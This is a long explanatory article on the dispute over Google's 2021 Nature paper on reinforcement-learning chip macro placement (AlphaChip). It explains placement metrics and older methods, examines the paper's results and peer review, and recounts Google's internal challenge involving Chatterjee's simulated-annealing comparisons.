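# The AlphaChip dispute: Google's chip-placement paper in Nature, the attempts to reproduce it, and the journals' response

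## How chip blocks are placed and how a placement is judged

AlphaChip is Google's name for a program that decides where the largest components of a computer chip go. It uses reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. In June 2021 the journal *Nature* published a Google paper reporting that the method could lay out a section of a chip in under six hours, with results as good as or better than those of human engineers. Researchers inside and outside Google disputed the comparison. The argument has since involved a firing, a lawsuit, a retracted commentary and two rounds of reproduction work at the University of California, San Diego (UC San Diego). Much of the technical disagreement is about which older methods Google compared its program with and which measurements it used, so this section describes those first.

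### Components and the order of work

Engineers divide a modern chip into dozens of blocks and lay out each one separately. A block contains two kinds of component, standard cells and macros. Standard cells are small logic elements, and a block holds tens of thousands to millions of them. Macros are large rectangles of fixed shape, usually memory arrays, and are far fewer. Ariane, an open processor design that appears throughout the dispute, has 133 macros and roughly 100,000 standard cells. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2025), the second of the UC San Diego studies, reports 324 macros and more than 2.5 million cells for MemPool Group, a larger open design.

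A block's netlist lists its components and the connections required between them. Each connection, called a net, is a set of pins (connection points on the components) that must be wired together. The netlist does not include the components' positions. Macro placement means choosing positions for the macros so that the rest of the block can be laid out well around them.

Macros are placed early in the design process. *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual order. Logic synthesis turns a written description of what the circuit should do into a netlist. Floorplanning then sets the outline of the block and the positions of its large parts, including macros. Next, one program fits the standard cells into the remaining space, another builds the network that distributes the clock signal, and a router draws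 the wires across the chip's metal layers. Every later step has to work around the macros, and a poor arrangement of them may leave no good place for the standard cells.

### Estimating wire length

Long wires slow signals down, use power and take up room that other wires need. But nobody knows how long the wires will be until the router has drawn them, so placement programs work with an estimate. The most common is half-perimeter wirelength, or HPWL. For each net, draw the smallest upright rectangle that contains all its pins, and add the rectangle's width to its height:

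HPWL(net) = (max x − min x) + (max y − min y)

The HPWL of a block is the sum of this over all its nets.

A net with four pins at (0, 1), (2, 4), (3, 0) and (5, 2) has x coordinates from 0 to 5 and y coordinates from 0 to 4, so its HPWL is 5 + 4 = 9. Chip wires run horizontally and vertically, and the shortest set of such wires joining these pins has length 10, so the estimate is slightly low. Moving the pin at (5, 2) to (3, 2) reduces the HPWL to 7. Moving the pin at (2, 4) to (4, 4) instead shortens the wiring from 10 to 9, but the HPWL stays at 9 because it depends only on the smallest and largest x and y coordinates.

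Though crude, HPWL is fairly accurate. It equals the shortest possible wiring length for nets with two or three pins, and its error on real circuits is about 8 percent, according to Lienig (2022) in *VLSI Physical Design*, a set of textbook slides. It is also much faster than a full evaluation. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2020) reported in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the preprint that preceded the *Nature* paper, that a commercial tool takes many hours, sometimes more than a day, to evaluate one design properly. A learning program needs hundreds of thousands of scored attempts. Even at one hour each, 100,000 evaluations would take a single machine more than eleven years, so Mirhoseini and colleagues wanted a score that a computer could calculate in milliseconds.

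Two easily confused versions of HPWL are in use. The full version includes the pins on standard cells, so it can be computed only after those cells are placed. The macro-only version ignores those pins and can be computed once the macros are placed. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *EGGPlacer* that a layout with an excellent macro-only score can leave the cells too little space, or space in the wrong places. Most learning-based placement programs have nonetheless used the macro-only version as their target.

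### What engineers measure at the end

Once the router has finished, a design tool can report the layout's routed wirelength (the total length of the drawn wires), power consumption and area. Area usually means the area of the standard cells, because the macros and the outline of the block keep their size. The standard-cell area can change because design tools add extra cells, called buffers, to speed up slow connections.

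Slack, the measure of timing, is the margin by which a signal gets through its path within the allowed time. Negative slack means the signal is late. Worst negative slack (WNS) is the slack of the path that misses its limit by the most, and total negative slack (TNS) is the sum for all late paths. If three paths miss by 50, 30 and 20 picoseconds, WNS is −50 and TNS is −100. One human-made layout of Ariane in the UC San Diego tests had a WNS of −88 picoseconds against a clock period of 1,300.

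To test how well the quick estimates predict these results, Wang and colleagues ran six placement programs on a set of open circuits, carried every layout through to routing, and compared the scores. Full HPWL tracked routed wirelength very closely, but macro-only HPWL tracked it weakly. Routed wirelength was itself only weakly related to WNS and TNS, so a program can shorten wires and still produce a slower chip. On Ariane, for example, AutoDMP, which automatically tunes another placer's settings, produced wires 17 percent shorter than the default open-source flow, but its WNS was nearly twice as bad and its TNS more than three times as bad. Wang and colleagues attribute the worse timing to the repair stage, which had added fewer buffers.

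Zhou and colleagues found that the link between HPWL and routed wirelength is stronger with some standard-cell placement programs than with others, even when the programs are built on closely related mathematics.

*See it to Place it* (2026) argues that placers should still be judged by wire length, because wire length is a physical cause of delay and power use, and because the final numbers mix the quality of the macro placement with the choices that later software makes. The noise in timing results supports the second reason. Cheng and colleagues ran one annealing program (the method is explained below) on the same version of Ariane with ten different random seeds. Routed wirelength varied by about 2 percent from best to worst, while TNS ranged from −37 to −141 nanoseconds. A single win on TNS is therefore weak evidence that one method beats another, and a convincing claim about timing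 requires repeated runs or many designs.

### Placement methods before 2021

In the oldest method, an engineer positions the macros by hand, runs a tool to place the cells, and checks where wires crowd together or signals arrive late. The engineer then moves the macros that seem to be causing trouble and tries again. Mirhoseini and colleagues wrote that this takes several weeks per block, but the experts at IBM Research, ETH Zurich and UC San Diego who contributed layouts to the UC San Diego tests took under 12 hours per design. The two figures probably don't cover the same things, since a production schedule can include waiting for tools and changes to the circuit itself.

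Simulated annealing dates from the 1980s and is named after the slow cooling of metal. The program starts from a complete layout and makes a small random change by shifting one macro, swapping two, or flipping one. If the change lowers the cost, the program keeps it. If the change raises the cost, the program may still keep it, under the standard rule with probability e^(−Δ/T), where Δ is the rise in cost and T is a number called the temperature. It therefore accepts a rise equal to the temperature about 37 percent of the time, and a rise of five times the temperature less than 1 percent of the time. The program starts with a high temperature and gradually lowers it, so that it can move away from a mediocre layout early on and later accepts few changes that raise the cost.

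Annealing dominated the field until the mid-1990s, when circuits became too large for it. In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), Igor Markov, a placement researcher who became one of the main critics of the Google paper, writes that annealing is useful for up to about 100,000 movable components. Macro placement can still fall within that range, because a block has only a few hundred macros and a program can group the standard cells into a thousand or so clusters.

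Partitioning programs replaced annealing for about a decade. Such a program cuts the netlist in two, trying to sever as few nets as possible, and assigns each part to one side of a region of the chip. It then cuts each part again, and continues until the pieces are small enough to arrange directly. This is fast and works for very large circuits. But the program does not revisit earlier cuts, so a bad first cut can spoil everything that follows. Minimising the number of cut nets also corresponds only loosely to minimising wire length.

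Analytical placement scores the whole layout with one function of all the components' coordinates and moves every component at once in the direction that lowers the score. Early versions model each connection as a spring. The springs alone would pull each component to the weighted average position of the components it connects to, crowding everything into the middle, so the program needs a second force to spread the components out.

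RePlAce, an academic program from UC San Diego, is the analytical placer that matters most in this story, because the *Nature* paper used it as a baseline. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2018), in *RePlAce*, gave its objective as

f(v) = W(v) + λD(v)

where v holds the coordinates of every macro and cell, W is a smoothed version of HPWL, and D is a penalty for overlap. To compute D, the program treats components as electric charges that repel each other, with larger components carrying more charge. The weight λ starts small, which lets short wires dominate, and then rises until the components have spread out. On the two oldest of its five public test sets RePlAce beat the best known HPWL results by an average of 2 percent. OpenROAD, an open-source suite of chip-design tools, still bases its placer on it, according to the documentation page *Global Placement*.

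Commercial tools had also moved to placing macros and standard cells together, whereas older flows fixed the macros first. Cadence, a large vendor of chip-design software, has included its Concurrent Macro Placer (CMP), which works this way, in its Innovus tool since the 2019 versions. CMP was on sale about two years before the *Nature* paper appeared.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a decision-making program called the agent observes a situation, picks an action, and eventually receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action in each situation, usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. Training runs many attempts and adjusts the policy after each batch so that actions leading to higher rewards become more likely. For macro placement, the situation is a partly filled block, and an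 action puts the next macro on one square of a grid. In the version that Mirhoseini and colleagues described, the reward is zero until the last macro is placed and then depends on a quick estimate of quality, the "proxy cost". *DiversePlace* (2026) shows that researchers still set up the problem in much the same way, placing one macro at a time and blocking out illegal positions.

Within a single attempt, the agent cannot move a macro once it has placed it. Markov regards this as a handicap, since annealing can go back and swap two macros and an analytical program can move thousands of components at once. The counterargument is that an agent can carry experience from one chip to the next, while the older programs start every design from scratch. Only experiments can show whether that transfer is large enough to make up for a less flexible search.

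### Shared designs and fair comparisons

Placement researchers have long settled such questions with public contest designs. Companies release the designs, and anyone with a new method runs it on the same files and publishes the HPWL. The familiar contest designs listed in *Reinforcement Learning Policy as Macro Regulator Rather than Macro Placer* (2024) are sizeable, with about 211,000 to 2.2 million cells. RePlAce was tested on five public suites before publication. Markov says HPWL suits this purpose because it doesn't depend on the manufacturing technology. Halving every coordinate halves every HPWL, so the ranking of two layouts stays the same.

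However, many of the older public designs come in a simplified format without the files a tool needs to route wires and analyse timing. Researchers can use them to compare which program gets the lowest HPWL, but they learn little about the finished chip. Google's researchers have criticised the reliance on old contest designs, and their opponents partly agree. Cheng and colleagues dropped one of the older suites from their 2025 tests and adapted newer open designs, with enough supporting data to carry each layout through routing. The 20 circuits that Wang and colleagues assembled serve the same purpose.

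Testing programs on the same designs isn't enough for a fair comparison, because most of these programs can find better layouts when they run longer. An annealer given twice as long will usually improve its layout, so a developer who stops it early can make almost any rival look good. Markov's rule for a fair test is that a new method should reach better quality in the same time, reach the same quality in less time, or improve both. Otherwise, the result may only reflect which program had longer to run.

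Comparisons of running time also have to account for the hardware used. On BlackParrot, an open four-core processor, Cheng and colleagues counted 896 CPU-hours for annealing (80 threads for 11.2 hours), 2.64 for CMP and 0.31 for RePlAce. To hold the later stages constant, they fed each program's macro positions into the same version of the same commercial tool, which discarded any existing cell positions and then placed the cells, built the clock network and routed the wires.

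## The 2021 Nature paper: method, results and peer review

Google's researchers first described their method in an April 2020 preprint (Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2020). *Nature* received a manuscript that November, accepted it on 13 April 2021 and published it on 9 June as *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021). The paper said that the method's layouts were better than or comparable to human ones "in all key metrics", and that Google had used the method to design the next generation of its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the company's own AI chips.

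### Preparing the block

To make the problem smaller, the program first uses hMETIS, an existing partitioning program, to group millions of standard cells into a few thousand clusters while cutting as few nets as possible. From then on it treats each cluster as one object and calculates wire lengths as if every wire leaving a cluster began at the cluster's centre.

Next it lays a grid over the block. The grid can have up to 128 rows and 128 columns, but the experiments used about 30 of each on average, or about 900 squares. The centre of each macro has to sit on the centre of a square. Even with these simplifications, the paper puts the number of possible layouts at more than 10^2500 for 1,000 clusters on 1,000 squares, compared with about 10^360 for the board game Go.

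In *The False Dawn*, an early version of his critique, Markov (2023) points out that modern analytical placers can put a macro anywhere, while the *Nature* method's coarse grid pushes small macros apart and lengthens the wires between them.

The program places the macros from largest to smallest, because there may be no room left for a large macro at the end.

### How the network chooses a position

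The program builds a numerical description of the circuit for the neural network from a graph whose nodes are the macros and the clusters. The weight of the link between two nodes depends on how many registers lie between them. A register is a small storage element that holds a signal until the next tick of the clock. The weight is 1 with no registers in between, and each register halves it. Beyond four registers there is no link. The weights give the network a little information about timing, because a signal must travel between neighbouring registers within one clock period.

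Each node starts with a vector of 32 numbers, which a small network computes from the node's type, width, height and position. The program then repeats two updates:

e_ij = fc(v_i, v_j, w_ij)

v_i = mean of e_ij over all neighbours j

Here v_i and v_j are the vectors of two linked nodes, w_ij is the weight of the link, and fc is a trained layer that turns these 65 numbers (32 + 32 + 1) into a new 32-number vector for the link. Each node's new vector is the average of its links' vectors. After k rounds, a node's vector reflects everything up to k links away. The authors call this design Edge-GNN, for edge-based graph neural network.

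The researchers first trained the network on a separate task. They generated 2,000 layouts for each of five TPU blocks and trained the network to predict the wirelength and congestion of all 10,000. Then they removed the last layer, which made the prediction, and used the rest as the front end of the agent. They reasoned that a network able to predict the quality of layouts of unfamiliar circuits must have a useful representation of them.

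To place a macro, the agent combines a vector for the whole circuit, one for the current macro, and data about the manufacturing technology. Five more layers expand these into a 128 × 128 map with a probability for each square. A mask rules out squares where the macro would overlap another or push the local density above 0.6. The program then picks one of the remaining squares at random, weighted by these probabilities, and moves on to the next macro.

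Once the last macro is in place, a force-directed method positions the clusters. This method, an early spring-based form of analytical placement, limits how far an object can go in one move to stop the layout from oscillating.

The program can now score the layout and update the agent. It does so with proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm that maximises

E[min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)]

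In this formula, A is how much better an action turned out than was predicted by a second network, the value network. The ratio r is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clip removes any gain from moving r outside a narrow band around 1, so one lucky layout can't change the policy too much.

### The proxy cost

The reward for a finished layout is the negative of its proxy cost:

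proxy cost = wirelength + λ × congestion + γ × density

Wirelength is a normalised sum of HPWL over all nets. For congestion, the program assumes a simple route for each net, adds up how much of each square's wiring capacity the routes use, smooths the result and averages the most crowded tenth. Density measures how full the squares are. Mirhoseini and colleagues set the congestion weight λ and the density weight γ to 0.01 in the *Nature* paper. The preprint used the same congestion weight but had no density term and treated density only as a limit.

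Ariane, the open processor design, shows how the terms combine. *Circuit Training*, the documentation for the code that Google released in 2022, lists the paper's average results on Ariane over eight runs as 0.1198 for wirelength, 0.9718 for congestion and 0.5729 for density. With the published weights,

0.1198 + 0.01 × 0.9718 + 0.01 × 0.5729 ≈ 0.135

and wirelength makes up 89 percent of the total. The UC San Diego tests of the released code used weights of 0.5. On the same three measurements that gives

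0.1198 + 0.5 × 0.9718 + 0.5 × 0.5729 ≈ 0.892

and wirelength falls to 13 percent. The weights of 0.01 do seem to be the ones behind the paper's charts, because the chart that includes Ariane has a cost scale that stops at 0.25. So proxy costs from the paper and from the later tests are not comparable, and an agent trained with one set of weights is solving a rather different problem from an agent trained with the other.

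The authors tested the effect of the congestion weight on one TPU block and found the best compromise at 0.1, ten times the value they give for their experiments. Worst negative slack (WNS) and total negative slack (TNS) were also lower at that setting.

Neither WNS nor TNS appears in the formula. The authors acknowledged that they did not optimise timing directly and relied on its correlation with wirelength, which Wang and colleagues later found to be weak on openly available circuits. Markov considers it misleading to credit the method with timing gains, since tools that run later in the design flow optimise timing and the paper does not test whether the gains exceed the noise.

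### Pre-training and fine-tuning

An agent can start on a new block with random settings ("from scratch") or with settings learned from other blocks ("pre-training"). The authors' largest pre-training set had 20 TPU blocks, and they trained on it for 48 hours using 20 workers, each with one graphics processor (GPU) and ten ordinary processors (CPUs). A pre-trained agent can place an unfamiliar block in less than a second. For the main results, they trained it further on the target block ("fine-tuning"), using 16 workers for up to six hours. Fine-tuning stopped early if two hours passed without an improvement of at least 0.5 percent.

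The paper's evidence for pre-training consists of proxy costs. On four TPU blocks and Ariane, a pre-trained agent fine-tuned for 12 hours reached a lower cost than one trained from scratch for 24 hours. On Ariane, the pre-trained agent converged more than 30 hours sooner. Pre-training on 20 blocks gave better results on a new block than pre-training on five, which gave better results than pre-training on two. But as Cheng and colleagues point out, the paper does not show that pre-training improves the final chip measurements.

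Markov calls the six-hour figure misleading because it leaves out 48 hours of pre-training, a step older methods don't need. Pre-training took 960 GPU-hours (20 GPUs for 48 hours), and fine-tuning took at most 96 per block (16 GPUs for 6 hours). Divided among the five test blocks, pre-training adds 192 GPU-hours to each, twice the maximum for fine-tuning. A company that reuses one agent for dozens of blocks across several chips would spend far less pre-training time per block, so the objection applies more to the published comparison than to the method in regular use.

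The developers explain in *Circuit Training* that "fast" in the paper's title refers to the designer's time. RePlAce took under an hour on a single CPU and also places the standard cells, but they argue that a program that finishes in a minute saves no time if engineers then spend weeks repairing its layout.

### Results on five blocks

The main results compare the method with RePlAce and with human engineers. For the method and RePlAce, the researchers fixed the macro positions and let a commercial tool place the standard cells. The human layouts were the production design of the previous TPU, and the TPU design team supplied their measurements, possibly from a slightly different version of the tool. The measurements were taken after the tool had planned rough wire paths but before it had drawn the wires in detail, so they could differ from measurements of the finished chips.

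Lower is better throughout. The paper gives slack as a positive number, so a WNS of 84 means the slowest path is 84 picoseconds late.

| Block | Method | Wirelength (m) | Power (W) | Area (µm²) | WNS (ps) | TNS (ns) | Horizontal congestion (%) | Vertical congestion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google's method | 51.29 | 3.59 | 1,681,767 | 84 | 23.3 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| 1 | Human | 51.12 | 3.74 | 1,680,790 | 136 | 47.6 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
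| 1 | RePlAce | 52.14 | 3.70 | 1,693,139 | 374 | 233.7 | 1.82 | 0.06 |
| 2 | Google's method | 59.11 | 3.13 | 694,757 | 59 | 170 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| 2 | Human | 62.92 | 3.56 | 830,470 | 75 | 98.1 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| 2 | RePlAce | 61.07 | 3.52 | 785,655 | 97 | 6.6 | 1.58 | 0.06 |
| 3 | Google's method | 20.80 | 1.38 | 868,101 | 11 | 2.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 3 | Human | 20.74 | 1.42 | 869,779 | 18 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
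| 3 | RePlAce | 18.84 | 1.36 | 867,390 | 193 | 3.9 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 4 | Google's method | 28.50 | 2.21 | 942,867 | 52 | 0.7 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 4 | Human | 29.16 | 2.17 | 947,766 | 58 | 17.9 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 4 | RePlAce | 27.37 | 2.21 | 944,211 | 58 | 11.2 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 5 | Google's method | 36.59 | 3.28 | 1,472,302 | 68 | 141.0 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 5 | Human | 37.99 | 3.23 | 1,480,881 | 107 | 97.2 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
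| 5 | RePlAce | 31.83 | 3.24 | 1,477,283 | 156 | 254.6 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The five blocks in the Nature paper's results table are all Google's own. The authors withheld their details as confidential, took the human layouts from a TPU, and described the blocks as having millions of standard cells, whereas Ariane has about 100,000. The paper shows Ariane only in pictures and proxy costs, and does not compare its layout with one by RePlAce or a human. Some accounts nevertheless describe the test set as four TPU blocks and Ariane, and a table in *The False Dawn* lists only four TPU blocks. The count of four comes from the chart on pre-training, which shows four TPU blocks and Ariane.

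Counting the best result on each block gives:

| Measure | Google's method | Human | RePlAce |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNS | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| TNS | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Area | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Power | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Wirelength | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Horizontal congestion | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Vertical congestion | 2, plus a tie | 2, plus a tie | 0 |

The method does best on WNS, by a wide margin. If the three methods were equally good, a given one would have about a 1 in 243 chance of winning all five blocks. That calculation assumes that nobody chose the blocks with the result in mind, and Markov notes that Google had many more blocks available. WNS is also noisy, and the authors did not report repeated runs for it. They repeated the fine-tuning on Ariane with eight random seeds, but reported only the proxy costs, which barely changed between seeds.

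The authors classed timing and congestion as constraints, and area, power and wirelength as the quantities to minimise. On those three measures, their method had six of the fifteen best results, RePlAce five and the human engineers four. Most of the gaps in area were tiny, but on Block 2 their method's layout had 16 percent less area than the human one and used 12 percent less power.

Block 2 also has the method's worst TNS, at 170 nanoseconds against 6.6 for RePlAce. No path was more than 59 picoseconds late, so at least 2,880 paths must have been late. A tool that left many slightly late paths unrepaired would add fewer buffers, so the layout would be smaller and use less power. This may have happened here, but nobody outside Google can check.

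Mirhoseini and colleagues wrote that their method "outperforms or matches" the human layouts in area, power and wirelength. The method is never more than 2 percent worse on those three measures, so the claim is fair if a difference of that size counts as a match. The abstract's claim about all key metrics is harder to defend, because the human engineers did better on TNS on three of the five blocks, by 31 percent or more each time.

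The strength of the human baseline is unclear. Markov complains that the paper gives no information about the engineers' qualifications or effort. *Circuit Training* replies that the TPU team used commercial placement tools, and that licence terms prevented Google from publishing a direct comparison with them. The time saved is also uncertain. The preprint gives several weeks for the human work, while the *Nature* text gives several months, though one of its figure captions still says weeks. In slides for a 2022 chip-design conference, Groeneveld put question marks beside a figure of six weeks.

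### How the paper treated RePlAce

RePlAce produced the shortest wires on three blocks, and its wires on Block 5 were 13 percent shorter than those of Google's method. The authors still judged it the weaker program because they considered its layouts of Blocks 1, 2 and 3 unusable. They counted a layout as unusable if its WNS was "considerably above" 150 picoseconds or its congestion exceeded 1 percent. Without the three rejected layouts, Google's method has eight of the fifteen best results on area, power and wirelength, but it still has the shortest wires on only one block.

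The preprint set the timing limit at 100 picoseconds. Applied strictly, that limit would also have ruled out the human layouts of Blocks 1 and 5, which came from a production chip. Both layouts meet the revised limit of 150 picoseconds, and the revision does not change the verdict on RePlAce.

*Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Goldie and Mirhoseini, 2020) announced the preprint on Google's research blog, and a June 2021 note on the same page describes the *Nature* methods as an improvement. Yet every number in the *Nature* paper's results table matches the preprint's. Only the description around the numbers differs. The *Nature* version adds a density term to the reward, lists production settings instead of default ones for the commercial tool, and reports RePlAce's running time as under one hour instead of between 1 and 3.5 hours. The team probably corrected its account of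 the old experiments and did not run new ones.

The Google researchers gave RePlAce the clustered netlist rather than the full one. Markov objects that RePlAce was designed to move millions of small components, and that large clusters are hard to pack without overlap. The researchers reported that clustering improved RePlAce's results on their blocks. Both could be right, since the effect may depend on the circuit, but outsiders cannot check the reported result because the blocks are private. The researchers also lowered the density limit to 0.6 because RePlAce did better with it, and otherwise kept the default settings.

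### The comparison with simulated annealing

The paper also tested simulated annealing by replacing the agent with an annealing program and keeping the rest of the system. The annealer used swaps, shifts and flips with equal probability and minimised the same proxy cost. For each block, the researchers ran it 80 times, covering eight starting temperatures, two run lengths and five random seeds, and kept the best result. On average, the annealer's wirelength was 14.4 percent higher than the agent's and its congestion 24.1 percent higher. The per-block figures in the preprint vary a good deal. The annealer's wirelength was close to the agent's on Block 1 (0.048 against 0.047) but much higher on Block 3 (0.044 against 0.034).

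These are all proxy measurements. The paper gives no timing (WNS, TNS), power or area figures for the annealed layouts, so it shows only that the agent was better than simulated annealing at lowering the proxy cost.

The authors argued that the annealer had more compute, counting 2,880 CPU-hours per block for annealing (80 runs on two CPUs for 18 hours) and 1,920 for the agent, treating one GPU as ten CPUs. But each annealing run was a separate search with only 36 CPU-hours, while the agent used all 1,920 in one search. The count also leaves out pre-training, which comes to 19,200 CPU-hours at the same conversion rate. Picking the best of 80 runs does help an annealer, though. Markov adds that the paper does not explain where the annealer's macros started, which can matter a lot. Other researchers at Google soon built a stronger annealer, which became the centre of the internal dispute.

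In production, Google had combined the two approaches. After the agent finished, an annealing step adjusted the layout, mainly because the agent could not flip macros. This step shortened the wires by about 1 percent on average and brought the total running time to about eight hours. Google later replaced it with a simpler step that takes a few minutes. According to *Circuit Training*, the published comparison used no such post-processing.

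### What the reviewers asked

*Nature* thanked Jakob Foerster and at least one anonymous reviewer. Andrew Kahng, a professor at UC San Diego and a co-author of RePlAce, later disclosed that he had been Reviewer 3. In his 2022 statement, *For the Record*, he wrote that he took part in the review between November 2020 and March 2021.

Reviewer 2 asked the authors to test their method on the public benchmark suites from placement contests, and called such comparisons standard in the academic community. Markov attributes a similar request to Reviewer 3. The published paper has no results on these suites. In *Circuit Training*, the developers publicly explained that they were concentrating on modern chips, that they had since reported results on one public set in a separate 2021 article, and that anyone could now run the code on other designs. In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for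 IC Macro Placement*, Markov objects that designs in that public set have only a handful of macros.

Reviewer 3 questioned the treatment of RePlAce, three of whose five results the authors had greyed out for poor timing or congestion. The reviewer asked at what stage they had measured these, and asked them to state clearly whether they had used RePlAce's timing-driven mode, which gives extra weight to connections on slow paths. According to the published paper, they took the measurements after the rough routing stage and did not use the timing-driven mode. They therefore rejected RePlAce's layouts of Blocks 1 and 3 at least partly on timing, after running the program without the mode meant to improve it. In Google's favour, the reward in its own method has no timing term either, though its agent did receive the register distances.

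The authors also told the reviewers that nothing moved the macros after the agent placed them. The paper does not mention the starting positions that the released code later turned out to use.

Kahng gave some weight to two assurances. The authors confirmed his understanding of the method's role in the "tapeout" of TPU-v5, the final design sent to the factory. In their revision of 26 March 2021, they also promised the code to anyone who made a reasonable request, which he thought went beyond the usual practice in chip-design research. The editor told Kahng that the authors had opted out of publishing the reviews, which he attributed to confidential material in their replies. *Nature* did not make the review file public until April 2022.

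### Reception and Kahng's commentary

Press coverage was enthusiastic. Data Center Dynamics' *Google uses AI to speed up chip design* said the system did the job much better and faster than Google's human engineers, a stronger claim than the results table supports. An opinion article in *Nature* called the work an important achievement and said "the technical expertise must be shared widely".

After accepting the paper, *Nature* asked Kahng to write an accompanying commentary of 800 to 900 words within two to three weeks, describing the work for non-specialists along with its strengths, shortcomings and implications. Kahng agreed on the understanding that readers could see the reviews and that the authors would release their code. He described the commentary as drawing attention to potentially groundbreaking work and inviting others to replicate it. He retracted the commentary in 2023.

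Replication was not yet possible when the commentary appeared, because the five test blocks and the 20 pre-training blocks were confidential and Google did not publicly release any code until seven months later.

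## The internal challenge at Google, 2020 to 2024

Several Google employees had already run the method when the *Nature* paper appeared, though outsiders could not. One group found that simulated annealing did at least as well, and spent about a year and a half trying to bring that result to Google's management and then to other researchers. Google refused to publish their manuscript and fired the manager who had led the work, Satrajit Chatterjee, who then sued the company.

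The fullest account of the early tests is Chatterjee's *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023), which he signed under penalty of perjury. He quotes many internal emails and reports, but he chose which ones to quote. He makes some allegations only "upon information and belief", meaning that he believes them without direct knowledge. At least one of his claims is wrong. He writes that the April 2020 preprint had no comparison with simulated annealing, but it did report one, on proxy costs.

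### What Google asked Chatterjee's team to test

Chatterjee has a Berkeley doctorate in chip-design software and worked at Intel before joining Google's research division in 2018. Google asked him to work on selling or licensing the placement method to chipmakers, according to Android Police's *Google fires another researcher as it confronts challenges with AI*, which draws on New York Times reporting. Employees knew the project as Morpheus. Chipmakers already owned commercial placement tools, so his team, called Kernel, had to find out whether Morpheus was better.

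In the summer of 2020 the team circulated a slide deck in which it judged Cadence's CMP and a rival product "competitive with Morpheus" and advised against turning Morpheus into a product for the time being. The rival product came from a chip-design software company that Chatterjee calls "Company S".

*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) gives a very different account of the commercial comparison. It describes a blind internal study from May 2020 that compared their method with the latest versions of two leading commercial tools. The method won 13 comparisons, lost four and tied three against one tool, and won 15, lost one and tied four against the other. Goldie and Mirhoseini were the lead authors on the *Nature* paper, and Dean, who also co-wrote it, headed Google's research division at the time. Chatterjee's team was probably criticising this same study, since he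 also mentions 20 blocks and two commercial tools.

Chatterjee objects to how the Morpheus team ran the comparison. He says that more than a third of the CMP runs never finished, and that the team counted them as wins for its own method without finding out why they had failed. The commercial tools ran on default settings, while the Morpheus team adjusted its cost functions and algorithms for each block. He counted eight variants of the method among its 13 first places.

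If both sides are describing the same 20 blocks, at least seven CMP runs failed. Without those seven, the method's lead over CMP shrinks to 8 to 1 or 6 to 4, depending on which of the two tools CMP was. Google's method would still be ahead, but nobody had tuned the tools it was compared with. Chatterjee's own tallies also differ slightly. He wrote in a November 2020 memo that Morpheus had won half the cases, and in a June 2021 email that it had won 13 out of 20.

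### The annealing tests

The Kernel team also tested the learning agent against simulated annealing inside Google's system. On 13 October 2020 Chatterjee sent the results to Dean, Goldie and Mirhoseini. Annealing seemed to "reliably outperform" both the version of the agent later published in *Nature* and a simpler one. The team said it had not checked whether the better version of the agent was just repeating layouts it had memorised in training.

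A month later he sent senior managers a memo reporting that several members of the Morpheus team doubted its main claim, that reinforcement learning outperforms existing algorithms. They were concerned, he wrote, that the claim "is simply not true". The same month, Google's researchers submitted their paper to *Nature*. Chatterjee says that he did not know about the submission until the paper came out, and that the researchers had skipped Google's usual internal approval process.

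The managers disagreed about the memo. Quoc Le, who supervised Goldie and Mirhoseini, accused Chatterjee of undermining the project. Eli Collins, a vice president, thought the Morpheus researchers were excited about early results and perhaps hyped them, and that Chatterjee was rationally worried about overselling to an important partner. He did not think the researchers had cheated or that Chatterjee had bullied them. The discussion ended with a proposal for a "reconciliation" study.

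The Kernel team circulated that study around March 2021, and its finding was milder than the one from October. Annealing and the agent reached similar values on most blocks. Annealing did better on crowded blocks, ran faster, and did not need TPUs. Joe Jiang of the Morpheus team, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, then reproduced the experiments and wrote that his results were "consistent" with the study.

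If Chatterjee quotes Jiang accurately, this is the best-supported of the internal results, because someone from the other side repeated it. It is hard to reconcile with the *Nature* paper, where the annealer did clearly worse than the agent. The two studies may have used different blocks, but it is at least as likely that the *Nature* experiments used a weaker annealer. *Nature* accepted the paper only weeks after the reconciliation study, and the published version does not mention the study.

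### The Stronger Baselines manuscript

In June 2021, the month the *Nature* paper came out, Chatterjee and three other Google employees, including Sungmin Bae and Amir Yazdanbakhsh, began writing up their experiments for publication. Researchers from outside Google joined to help with tests on public circuits. Markov was also a co-author. They called the manuscript "Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement".

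Google never published it. An anonymous draft appeared online on 28 March 2022, according to slides by Cheng, Kahng and colleagues. Two Google employees confirmed to Reuters that the draft was genuine, according to Inquirer's *Google faces internal battle over AI research on speeding chip design* (2022). Chatterjee also calls it authentic, but says it is an older version and that he did not leak it. Many of the details below come from Markov's article *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, in which he describes work he co-authored.

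The manuscript's authors added two operations, "move" and "shuffle", to the swaps, shifts and flips of the *Nature* annealer. A move sends a macro to a position farther away, and a shuffle rearranges several macros at once. A shift reaches only a neighbouring position, so a macro needs many steps to cross a block with shifts alone, and the annealer may reject some of those steps because they raise the cost too much. A move takes the macro across in one step. A shuffle can find an improvement that no single swap would produce.

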